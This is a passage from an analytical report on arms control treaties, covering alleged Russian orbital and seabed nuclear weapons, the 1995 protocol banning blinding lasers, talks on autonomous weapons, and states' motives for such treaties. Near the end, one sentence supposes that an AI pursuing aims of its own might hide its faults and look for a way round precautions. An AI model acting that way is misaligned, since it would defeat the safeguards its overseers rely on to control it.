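Russia can legally build the satellite and keep it on the ground, but launching it with a nuclear warhead on board would violate Article IV as soon as it entered orbit, even if the weapon never exploded. An explosion would also violate the 1963 test ban. McNamara's arguments from 1967 would not excuse the launch, because this satellite would stay in orbit and carry a real weapon.

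Proving a violation would be difficult because the treaty has no procedure for checking what a satellite carries. According to Cotterell, a joint report published by three think tanks in November 2026 concludes that verification is feasible but hard. Its options include inspections before launch and joint trials of ways to detect a warhead in orbit. Russia would have to consent to the inspections, and it has little reason to do so if the allegation is true.

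### Conventional weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026, Troy Meink, the US Secretary of the Air Force, said that the United States had deployed weapons in space and would use them to defend its forces (Park, *US military confirms it has deployed weapons in space*, 2026). It was the first public acknowledgement of its kind. The Space Force said the weapons were meant for deterrence (Dinner, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*, 2026).

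The American government also plans to put missile interceptors in orbit as the central part of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence system. *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the two companies had completed ground tests by August 2026. Like the orbital bombs of the 1960s, most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment, so a working defence would need a great many.

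China may be working on something similar. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, allegedly fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth in October 2026. The story rests on sources who spoke to Reuters, and it is unclear whether the test succeeded. The Pentagon said it knew of the incident. LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites, found slightly odd behaviour on 2 September and 27 October, but not enough to link the satellite to a weapons test.

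These weapons would breach the Outer Space Treaty only if they carried nuclear, chemical or biological warheads. A separate 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned missile interceptors in space, but the United States left it in 2002. Governments can complain about the dangers of the present competition, but Article IV gives them no legal argument against it.

### Missiles on the seabed

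The Seabed Treaty had attracted little attention for decades when WDR and NDR reported in May 2026 that Russia was working on a secret project, called Skif ("Scythian"), to station nuclear missiles on the sea floor. The missiles would lie several hundred metres deep until someone activated them remotely, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026). Ukrinform's *Russia reportedly developing secret project to deploy nuclear missiles on seabed* adds that the missile may be a modified Sineva, which Russian submarines already carry, and that Western intelligence services have been watching the Zvezdochka, a ship they believe is involved.

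A capsule on the seabed would be attractive partly because it is far cheaper than a submarine. NATO would also find it hard to detect, which weakens the argument American negotiators relied on in 1969, that a nuclear installation on the seabed would be too large and conspicuous to hide.

The evidence again comes from a media investigation based on intelligence sources, and it describes a project under development. Nobody has publicly shown that a missile is on the seabed.

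If Russia put a nuclear missile capsule on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, it would clearly break the Seabed Treaty. An empty launcher would also break the treaty, which bans launching installations and other facilities specifically designed for such weapons. The Outer Space Treaty is less strict, since it allows an unarmed version of a nuclear satellite. Russia also could not claim that the capsule was a submarine if it could not move through the water.

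The location could still give Russia a defence. The Zvezdochka's home port, Severodvinsk, is on the White Sea, most of which Russia treats as its internal waters. A missile on the floor of that sea could be legal under the exemption for coastal states. If NATO governments found one farther out, they could observe it, demand consultations under Article III, and then take the matter to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

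## Why were blinding lasers banned before they were used, and has the ban held?

Blinding lasers were much closer to production in 1995 than nuclear missiles on the seabed had been in 1971. When delegates met in Vienna that September to discuss a ban, the US Army had just ordered its first batch and a Chinese company was advertising a rival model. Supporters of a ban objected to the injury the lasers would cause, not to any effect on the balance between the great powers.

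Lasers injure the eye easily because its lens focuses the beam onto a small spot on the retina. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse by directing more light into the eye. Armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and many of these work at wavelengths that reach the retina, so a rangefinder can blind someone by accident. Much of the argument in Vienna was about how to ban lasers designed to blind people without also banning these other military lasers.

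### From science fiction to a draft treaty

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few governments with an interest in such weapons objected, and most others thought the idea was science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, and followed the negotiations from inside. Sweden raised the matter at the UN that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

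The ICRC then found articles in military journals suggesting that armies were working on lasers to blind people. It held four expert meetings between June 1989 and April 1991. One compared blindness with other war wounds, because governments that opposed regulation argued that being blinded was better than being killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed whether the weapon already broke the rule against unnecessary suffering, which forbids weapons that injure soldiers more than is needed to stop them fighting.

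US Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that it did not, and that a laser injury was more humane than the injuries from comparable weapons, according to Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*. (Peters attended the Vienna conference for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, so both of these accounts come from people who wanted a ban.)

Comparing blindness with death overlooks how many soldiers survive conventional weapons. Weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties, by the figures Peters cites, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while a soldier with a ruined retina never does. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) added that soldiers would probably shoot the people they had blinded, so the laser would make killing easier instead of replacing it.

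That is a good answer to the claim that blinding lasers are merciful, but it doesn't show that blindness is worse than the loss of both legs, an injury armies may still inflict with artillery. The officials and scientists at the last meeting disagreed about whether the weapon was already illegal, but the vast majority wanted specific rules anyway.

### Two weapons near production, and a reversal in Washington

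The chance to write those rules came from the campaign against landmines. In 1993 France requested a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten its rules on mines, and Sweden insisted on leaving room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers, and only the United States opposed having a protocol. The conference was likely to decide by consensus, so the United States alone could have blocked the protocol.

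The ICRC had meanwhile published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Doctors' and veterans' associations joined the campaign. But Doswald-Beck credits the appearance of two actual products with ending governments' indifference.

In spring 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco exhibited its ZM-87 "laser disturber" in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed injuring or "dizzying" the eyes of enemy soldiers among the weapon's main uses. The American counterpart was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a 42-pound device mounted on an M16 rifle. The US Army said the LCMS could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet, but officially described it as a weapon against optical equipment.

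In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and the Pentagon started a review. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, supporting a ban. The Army still signed a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 low-power training versions on 31 August. The next day, Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported talks on a ban. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had worded the policy to protect the LCMS. On 5 October, as the negotiators in Vienna settled their text, the Pentagon cancelled the programme.

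The Pentagon had little to lose from a ban. Jan Lodal, one of its senior officials, said that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that it met "no ascertainable military requirements". By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on blinding lasers without fully fielding one. A laser also needs a direct line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and the operator may not be able to tell whether the beam has hit anyone.

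American troops could also become targets of blinding lasers. The ICRC's experts had predicted that the weapons would be cheap and portable, and that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. The US Marine Corps already feared that enemy lasers would stop its troops from using binoculars. The campaign best explains why Washington changed its mind in the summer of 1995, though the weapon's poor military prospects probably explain why it could do so that quickly.

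China had not made its position clear, but on the first day of the talks its delegate said the country was ready to negotiate. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995.

### The four articles

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people with unenhanced vision. That phrase came from the new American policy, and the delegations disagreed about its meaning. France understood "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC objected to basing a ban on such an ambiguous word and persuaded the delegates to state that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions.

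Someone still has to show what a laser's designers intended. In 1995, nearly every government that spoke publicly about laser weapons, including those of the United States and Britain, said it was not developing lasers intended primarily to blind people. Norinco's leaflet would have been excellent evidence of intent in the case of the ZM-87, but a more careful manufacturer would not have printed one like it.

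"Unenhanced vision" means sight with the naked eye or with glasses or contact lenses. A laser designed only to injure people looking through binoculars or a gunsight therefore seems to fall outside Article 1.

The article also forbids transferring the banned weapons to any state or non-state group. Austria pushed for this because a party could otherwise supply a country outside the treaty. Goldblat's *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons* describes it as the first time the laws of war had banned both the use and the transfer of a specific weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention had banned both in 1993, but diplomats usually class it as a disarmament treaty. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four others replied that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The chairman had set aside four half-day sessions for the whole protocol because the conference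 was supposed to be about mines.

Article 2 covers every military laser, including rangefinders, and requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid causing permanent blindness, for instance by training their soldiers. The earlier draft would have prohibited blinding people with any laser as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany answered that the concern should be the victims, and proposed a ban on ordering soldiers to blind people. China found this too lenient because it would not cover a soldier who acted without orders.

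The compromise puts the duty on governments and does not explicitly prohibit deliberate blinding. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared at the end that they understood the protocol to prohibit it, and the American delegation objected to such statements.

Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use. On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations added in informal talks that this includes lasers used against optical equipment. The addition makes sense for a camera, because the beam destroys the sensor and any injury to somebody standing nearby is incidental. But a beam aimed at binoculars passes through the glass without damaging it and enters the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call that injury incidental. This is the more natural reading, but a government that wanted to keep such a laser could still cite the added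 words.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of vision, with "no prospect of recovery". The threshold is vision below 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. Professor Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained that this test suits cataracts, which blur the whole picture, better than lasers, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number anyway, and one admitted that its weapons designers needed it. The test also measures both eyes together, so under a literal reading, a laser that destroyed one eye and left the other healthy would not have caused permanent blindness.

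### What armies may still do with lasers

Armies may still use dazzlers, lasers that blind people temporarily. American forces used them in Iraq (Crootof, 2015, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*). Some of the eye and laser specialists whom Human Rights Watch cited in 1995 doubted that anyone could build a safe dazzler. A beam strong enough to dazzle someone far away may destroy the retina of someone close by, and a soldier in a hurry will sometimes misjudge the distance. A dazzler is lawful if its designers meant the effect to be temporary, but Article 2 requires users to take precautions against permanent harm.

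States may also use lasers that burn people to death, if they follow the other laws of war. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on the American legal website Just Security, calls this an apparent anomaly and doubts that it is wise to ban a particular technology. A related post on the site argues that the ban may become obsolete as doctors learn to treat blindness.

The medical objection is weaker than it looks, because Article 4 covers only injuries with no prospect of recovery. If doctors could reliably restore sight after a laser injury, the injury would no longer count as permanent blindness, and the ban would narrow without an amendment. The anomaly about burning is real, but it made agreement easier because governments could give up blinding lasers without giving up a more deadly weapon.

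### Has anyone broken it?

The protocol's clearest result is the cancellation of the LCMS, which came before the protocol was law anywhere. The Pentagon said it hoped to stop the spread of "a new and dangerous weapon". In 1996 Doswald-Beck also saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from the market, though this is weaker evidence than an official cancellation.

A government could easily have interpreted the protocol narrowly, as one American reaction showed. In November 1995 an Army lawyer wrote that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier, which would have meant that only mass blinding was forbidden. Two members of Congress complained, and Perry rejected the interpretation in May 1996. He added that the Pentagon had no intention of spending money on weapons it could not use. A successor could have reversed that policy without violating the protocol.

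The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. The United States did not ratify it until January 2009, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. China and Russia are also parties. Iran, North Korea and Syria have not even joined the parent convention.

It is also uncertain whether the protocol applies in civil wars. The delegates in Vienna agreed that it should, but the parent convention then covered mainly wars between states, and the delegates left the point out of the text when the talks on mines collapsed. A later amendment extended the convention to civil wars for the states that accept it. UNODA counted 90 such states in March 2025.

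The protocol has no inspectors, and its drafters dropped even a modest Austrian clause that would have required parties to consult one another about problems. Crootof nevertheless wrote in 2015 that no party had ever violated the protocol and that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in war. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, also from 2015, said that nobody had ever even produced such weapons. That claim is hard to reconcile with the group's own 1995 report, which described a Chinese model on sale and five American systems in prototype.

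Suspicious laser incidents began before the ban. American authorities reported four involving Soviet ships and US aircraft in late 1989, one with an eye injury. Two American service members suffered laser injuries in separate incidents during the Gulf War of 1991, and American medical intelligence thought such injuries "highly probable" in the Iran–Iraq war. These incidents don't prove that anyone used a weapon designed to blind, since a rangefinder can do the same damage, but they make it somewhat less certain that blinding lasers were banned before they were used.

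The best-known cases since then have the same problem:

- **Strait of Juan de Fuca, 1997.** A Canadian helicopter pilot and an American naval officer reported eye injuries after photographing a Russian merchant ship. The Pentagon found the officer's injury consistent with a laser but could not trace it to the ship, and a search found no laser on board. The evidence for an injury is fairly good, and the evidence for a weapon is poor.
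- **Korea, 2003.** American officers said that lasers from the North had illuminated two helicopters near the border. Nobody was hurt. Press reports suspected a ZM-87, but no one has produced the device, and North Korea is not bound by the protocol.
- **Djibouti, 2018.** The United States accused personnel at a Chinese base of pointing lasers at its aircraft and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. China denied it. The injuries were evidently not permanent blindness.
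- **South China Sea, 2023.** The Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors with a green laser, and released pictures of the beam. China said that its crew had used a hand-held speed detector and a pointer. The use of a laser is well documented here, but an intention to blind permanently is not.
- **Red Sea, 2025.** Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft. China denied this too, and Germany reported no injuries.

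All five happened in peacetime, when the protocol probably does not apply, and none involved a proven case of permanent blindness, so they don't show that anyone has broken the ban. But they show that aiming lasers at other countries' crews has become a fairly common form of harassment.

This is reassuring only to the extent that violations would be hard to hide. Doctors would notice widespread blinding because many soldiers would arrive at military hospitals with similar retinal burns. Isolated use would be much harder to detect, and a secret stockpile would not violate the ban.

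Newer lasers may be harder to classify. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) examines a large Chinese weapon as a dual-use system. If the LY-1 was built to shoot down drones and missiles, it can injure eyes without having been "specifically designed" to do so. Article 1 would then not apply, and China's main obligation would be to take precautions under Article 2.

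### A model for autonomous weapons?

In 2013 the members of the CCW began to discuss autonomous weapons. Two years later Human Rights Watch proposed the laser protocol as a model for banning them. It pointed out that governments had acted on moral revulsion and fear of proliferation before blinding lasers were in general use. They had also disagreed about whether existing law covered the lasers, and had settled the question by writing a specific rule.

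Its most practical argument is that a weapons ban can spare useful technology. In 1995 delegates worried that banning blinding lasers would interfere with rangefinders and bomb guidance, but the continued use of military and medical lasers over the next thirty years suggests that it did not. A ban on fully autonomous weapons could similarly leave self-driving cars and remote-controlled drones unaffected.

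Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, replied that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons have very little in common. She lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, drawing on Sean Watts's work and earlier research. Blinding lasers met most of them. States understood exactly what they were giving up, the ban was narrow, and dazzlers could often do the same job. Autonomous weapons meet only one, an active civil society campaign. They can work where a human would not survive or could not react in time, and armies already use some of them. An observer may be unable to tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

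A rule on autonomous weapons would also be hard to obey, even for a government that wanted to, without a coherent definition of autonomy. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, observed that nobody had yet proposed one for the purposes of the laws of war.

Human Rights Watch had already conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and it concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was even more urgent. Crootof answers that a more useful weapon is also harder to give up. Both can be right, since a ban can be urgently needed and still be unlikely to win states' acceptance. But we look to a precedent for evidence of how likely states are to accept a ban, and on that point Crootof has the better argument.

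Human Rights Watch could use the protocol's history to answer the objection about breadth. Lasers are a broad class too, and negotiators chose to make the ban narrow. The ICRC first proposed prohibiting blinding as a method of warfare, and governments narrowed the proposal until it no longer threatened equipment they valued. Negotiators could do the same with autonomy, for example by banning only autonomous weapons that target people. They would still have to deal with replaceability, because if militaries come to see targeting people as the valuable part of autonomy, a rule narrowed to protect what they value might restrict very little.

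People also object to blinding lasers and autonomous weapons for different reasons. The objection to blinding lasers is the injury they cause, whoever or whatever aims the beam. Human Rights Watch objects to autonomous weapons because they lack meaningful human control over the decision to kill, even if the wounds are ordinary. The laser protocol is therefore a precedent for banning a weapon early, but it isn't a model for writing a rule about control.

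States may regulate a weapon even if they refuse to ban it, and Crootof supported Human Rights Watch's request for a CCW expert group to work out what kind of rules were possible.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the members of the CCW agreed in Geneva to start developing rules on autonomous weapons and gave themselves two years to do so. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could be legally binding or optional, so the decision does not commit anyone to a treaty.

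Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed this.

Brazil, Austria and five other countries had earlier proposed opening negotiations on limiting machines that kill without human control, but the proposal failed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could also view it negatively. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

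The CCW still decides by consensus, as it did when it adopted the laser protocol, so any one of the leading military powers can block the text on autonomous weapons due in 2028. Those powers came to the 2026 talks wanting to continue developing such weapons, whereas the main opponent of the laser ban reversed its policy three weeks before the 1995 conference and cancelled its most advanced laser weapon during it.

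## Were misuse, stability and sovereignty the real motives?

When the American defence secretary, William Perry, backed a ban on blinding lasers in September 1995, he defended the Pentagon's other lasers in the same announcement. They gave American forces "a critical technological edge", according to the text that Doswald-Beck reprints. Keeping a military advantage is a separate motive from misuse, stability and sovereignty, and governments rarely write it into a treaty.

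The reasons governments put in writing are mostly in the preamble, the opening paragraphs that explain a treaty's purpose without creating any duties. The table sorts the preambles and the main arguments from the negotiations under the three rationales. The laser protocol has no preamble of its own, so its row uses the 1980 preamble of its parent convention, the CCW.

| Treaty | Misuse | Stability | Sovereignty |
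|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Preamble recalls the UN's 1963 call to keep mass-destruction weapons out of orbit | Preamble hopes for friendlier relations; Western governments rejected early Soviet terms as upsetting the military balance | Preamble reserves the benefits of space for all peoples; the treaty bans territorial claims |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Preamble cites the devastation of a nuclear war | Preamble warns that the spread of weapons makes nuclear war more likely | Preamble recalls the UN Charter's ban on force against other states; non-nuclear states feared permanent second-class status |
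| Seabed Treaty | Nothing specific | Preamble aims to prevent a nuclear arms race on the seabed | Preamble cites the common interest of mankind; Malta feared that a few countries would divide up the ocean floor |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Preamble aims to rule out any use of chemical weapons | Only a general wish for disarmament | Other governments refused to let the United States keep a reserve |
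| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Preamble cites unnecessary suffering; the campaign stressed the cruelty of blinding | Preamble hopes to end the arms race; campaigners warned that the lasers would spread quickly | Preamble recalls the duty to respect other states' sovereignty |

The NPT served all three rationales, though not equally. Misuse and stability are hard to separate in the treaty text that UNODA publishes, because nuclear war is both the harm the parties fear and the result they expect from proliferation. Sovereignty figured mainly in the complaints of countries that had to give up nuclear weapons.

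Sovereignty mattered most in the Outer Space Treaty. The U.S. State Department describes the treaty as modelled on the Antarctic Treaty and as an attempt to prevent "a new form of colonial competition". In 1960, President Eisenhower had proposed extending Antarctica's rules to space. The Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty keep the same weapons out of uninhabited places, but only the Seabed Treaty's preamble mentions an arms race, twice in NTI's copy. Ownership of the ocean floor was also a serious worry. The Federation of American Scientists records fears that, without clear rules, countries might come into conflict over its resources. But the Seabed Treaty left claims to the seabed open, while the Outer Space Treaty settled who owns the Moon.

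The misuse rationale for banning gas changed between 1925 and 1993. The 1925 ban on its use grew out of the rule against unnecessary suffering, according to *Rule 70. Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury*, part of the ICRC's study of the unwritten laws of war. The preamble to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in *CWC Treaty* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, doesn't mention suffering. It says the parties want to exclude any use of chemical weapons and to promote free trade in chemicals, an unusually frank statement of commercial interest. The concern has shifted from soldiers' suffering to who might acquire the weapons. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* lists state programmes, terrorists and lone individuals as ways the weapons could return.

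However, preambles are fairly weak evidence of motive. Four of these five, including the one in the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), contain the phrase "general and complete disarmament under strict and effective international control". No major power has come close to acting on it. Every government that signs a treaty has to accept its preamble, so at best the preamble shows which reasons governments were willing to give in front of one another.

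### Keeping an advantage

In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer (2018) treats advantage as a legitimate reason for arms control. He starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that if arms control is supposed to make war less likely, it needs a theory of why wars start. Scholars have at least three such theories, and each leads to a different purpose for arms control.

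- **Disarmament.** Some blame arms manufacturers, armed forces and the attitudes they promote. On this theory, arms control should shrink the influence of these groups along with the arsenals, and even a small treaty is worth having as a first step.
- **Stability.** Others blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first. A treaty should then limit those weapons and leave alone the ones that only make retaliation certain, such as missiles on submarines, which an enemy can't easily destroy in a surprise attack.
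- **Advantage.** If some governments are simply more aggressive than others, peace depends on keeping them weaker. A treaty should restrict the aggressive government more than its peaceful rivals, or restrict the kind of weapon it is best at building.

All three have problems. Disarmament could remove the forces that deter an attack, and it is often unclear whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. Giving peaceful governments the advantage is difficult because every government thinks it is peaceful.

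Maurer's stability is the same as the stability rationale here, but his other two purposes don't match misuse and sovereignty. He asks only how treaties prevent war, so a weapon that is merely cruel barely fits his scheme. Advantage also overlaps with misuse, because a government that expects its rival to misuse a weapon has a sincere reason to deny the rival that weapon and keep its own. American officials could believe both that proliferation was dangerous and that American weapons were not the problem. Sovereignty is closer to the concern about advantage as seen by a state that might lose, as either superpower might have lost the race to the Moon.

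The pursuit of advantage is easiest to see in the NPT. The treaty reserves nuclear weapons for five states, and Article VIII gives each of the five that is a party a veto over amendments. Cameron cites the historian Francis Gavin, who argues that American officials opposed proliferation because of its "power-equalizing effects", which would have made small states harder to coerce.

The other four treaties also left the United States with things it valued more than what it gave up. It kept its listening equipment on the seabed. It accepted a space treaty without general inspections partly because it judged that its own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, which few other countries could do. Its army lost little by giving up gas because it was stronger without it. Perry's announcement preserved the use of lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

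Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who worked in Britain, described this side of arms control early on. Arms Control Wonk's *Hedley Bull* (2012) calls him probably the least well-known founder of modern arms control theory. In a 1976 article, which Cameron quotes, Bull argued that the superpowers' accords really did reduce the risk of nuclear war, and did so in a way that served their joint interest in preserving "the existing distribution of power". Cameron applies the remark to the 1963 test ban, the NPT and the American–Soviet agreements of 1972.

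Bull had set out the problem thirteen years earlier in *Bombs and Balances* (Bull 1963), an October 1963 article for The Spectator. He reported the Chinese and French complaint that the new test ban was a way for the leading nuclear powers to lock in their superiority. The United States had by then carried out 259 tests, the Soviet Union 126 and Britain 21. If the tests were poisoning the air, why stop just as challengers were entering the field? Bull thought this objection went a long way towards undermining the sponsors' moral position. The sponsors could still reply that "any order must be someone's order, and any order is better than none". He expected this reply to persuade many onlookers but not the countries it was addressed to, and he doubted that an order in which China and France had no stake could be stable. The NPT later gave both countries a stake, as two of its five privileged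 members.

Advantage can't be the whole explanation. More than 180 countries joined the NPT without gaining any edge over the nuclear powers, mostly because they didn't want their neighbours to have the bomb. Sweden and the ICRC had no laser industry to protect when they campaigned against blinding weapons. But Sweden's first proposal made no progress for nine years, and the ban was adopted within weeks of the United States changing its position. Countries with little power can supply the reasons for a treaty, but the strongest countries have a large say in which of those reasons lead to one.

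### Does a treaty need shared reasons?

The best-documented case is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which is not one of the five. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. Maurer shows that even American officials could not agree on the treaty's purpose.

William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, wanted to stop missile defences because they thought these would upset the nuclear balance. Melvin Laird and David Packard, at the Defense Department, believed American industry could build better defences than the Soviet Union, and planned a system with twelve sites. The first phase of that system passed the Senate in August 1969 only on the vice-president's casting vote.

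Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for more than two sites in the near future. They began to support a strict treaty because it would hold the Soviet Union to the number that Congress would allow the United States. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed very low limits, and the Soviet side accepted the idea at once. When Congress later looked willing to fund four sites, the Defense Department regretted the offer and demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The final treaty allowed each country two.

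The Defense Department did win some smaller points. The treaty permitted testing at agreed ranges and research on new technology, and it let either side withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Smith's camp could therefore welcome the treaty as a permanent limit on a dangerous technology, while Laird's regarded it as a pause. In the 1980s disarmament campaigners also came to support the treaty, because they thought countries without missile defences would find it easier to cut their missiles.

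Officials who disagreed about the causes of war thus supported the same text, as did a rival government worried mainly about American technology. Bennett similarly concludes, in a study of how arms treaties come about, that it helps if each side trusts that the other believes in the treaty, but that a treaty can succeed without this trust. The NPT worked the same way within alliances. Countries gave up nuclear ambitions in return for protection, as Asterisk explains, and they didn't have to accept Washington's or Moscow's view of the world.

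When people support a treaty for different reasons, some of those reasons may later stop favouring it. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when supporters of missile defence saw a better chance of building one, and it used the withdrawal clause that Laird's side had insisted on. If everyone in Washington had wanted the treaty for stability, leaving would have been harder to justify. But the NPT has lasted more than half a century with equally mixed motives behind it, perhaps because countries benefit from their neighbours' restraint whatever the reasons for it.

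Treaties that depend on shame probably need more agreement than selfish motives provide. Nobody inspects for blinding lasers, so the protocol works partly because people find deliberate blinding repugnant. Bennett notes that such a taboo is legitimate only if small states support the treaty as well as large ones. A government can join for selfish reasons, but it can't shame another for threatening its technological edge, so it has to appeal to something the other side's public, doctors and soldiers also care about. The humanitarian case for the laser ban was therefore useful even if it wasn't what finally persuaded the Pentagon.

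### Were these technologies fully under human control?

The definition of human control used so far describes fairly well how designers intended these weapons to work, but the weapons' history includes many exceptions.

In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. An explosion would have failed the test of human control, because nobody had decided to use the bomb. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe to make them harder to use without permission.

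Unauthorised use is a different failure from an accident. When an officer fires a missile against orders, the missile does what the officer intends, but the government has lost control of the officer.

According to Cameron, citing Gavin, American policymakers feared that more nuclear states would raise the risk of accidental as well as deliberate nuclear war. This fear was reasonable, because a poor country with a few hastily built bombs might lack good locks or reliable radar. Analysts also worried that superpowers drawn into a small nuclear war might attack each other by miscalculation.

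The NPT contains no rule about accidents and doesn't require locks on nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with accidents separately, by setting up a hotline in 1963 and agreeing in 1971 that each would guard against accidental or unauthorised launches and tell the other at once if something went wrong. They evidently took the danger seriously, but they didn't need it to justify the NPT.

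The stability rationale does resemble the fear of accidents. Two leaders who have perfect command of their missiles can still lose control of a crisis and end up in a war that neither wanted, because each fears that the other will fire first.

Gas drifted off target more often than bombs missed theirs. At Loos in 1915, chlorine drifted back onto British soldiers, causing more than 2,000 casualties but few deaths. Some of the officers in charge of the cylinders had wanted to wait for a better wind, but their superiors ordered them to go ahead. In 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after an American aircraft sprayed the nerve agent VX on a nearby test range. The public outcry added to the pressure on President Nixon, who promised the following year that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons.

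Drift therefore helped the political case against gas and gave generals a reason to dislike the weapon. But the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban doesn't depend on drift, and would apply equally to a gas that harmed only its intended targets.

Radiation is the best evidence that states sometimes did regulate effects they had failed to control. An American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and its fallout injured Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Radiation from the 1962 test in space damaged satellites and lasted much longer than American scientists had expected. The parties to the 1963 test ban stated in its preamble that they wanted to end radioactive contamination of the environment. The Chinese and French question about timing is a good reason to doubt that ending contamination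 was the sponsors' main motive, but the public did fear fallout, and the tests had done harm.

The Outer Space Treaty itself has rules of this kind, in articles unrelated to weapons. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object is liable for the damage it does to others, even if unintended. Article IX requires states to avoid harmful contamination of space and of the Earth. These duties make sense only if some objects will fail. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. The laser protocol's duty to take precautions also addresses unintended harm.

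In each of these cases, a device failed or its effects spread too far. Once people understand such a failure, they can usually make it rarer, with a lock or a better weather forecast, and the weapon will not hide its faults or look for a way round the precaution. Many people fear that AI could pursue aims of its own, and a device that did so might do both. None of the five treaties contains a rule for such a device.

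These technologies were therefore not fully under human control, and imperfect control of nuclear weapons influenced the argument for the NPT. Perfect control would have somewhat weakened the case for the five treaties, most of all for the NPT, but there would still have been good reasons for them. Even if every bomb had had a perfect lock and the wind had always blown towards the enemy, Moscow would still have feared a West German bomb, Iraq would still have gassed Halabja, and a laser would still have blinded a soldier for life. The 1963 test ban, however, would have lost much of its public appeal.

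## Did the treaties change what states did?

Most parties to these treaties have kept them. As far as anyone knows, no country has put a nuclear weapon in orbit or on the seabed, and North Korea is the only country that has left the NPT and built a bomb. But a country can keep a treaty without changing its plans. Ireland, for example, would almost certainly have no nuclear weapons even without the NPT. To measure a treaty's effect, we need to know what its members would have done without it, and nobody can observe that.

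### High compliance may mean that a treaty required little

The selection effect, by which treaties attract countries that would have behaved the same way anyway, also affects which rules a treaty includes. Negotiators tend to leave out rules they expect governments to break.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) bases its argument on the negotiators' caution. It responds to a group of scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states generally comply with international agreements even without the threat of punishment. These scholars blamed most violations on ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, or social and economic change. They recommended technical help and better ways to settle disputes, and thought sanctions mostly useless.

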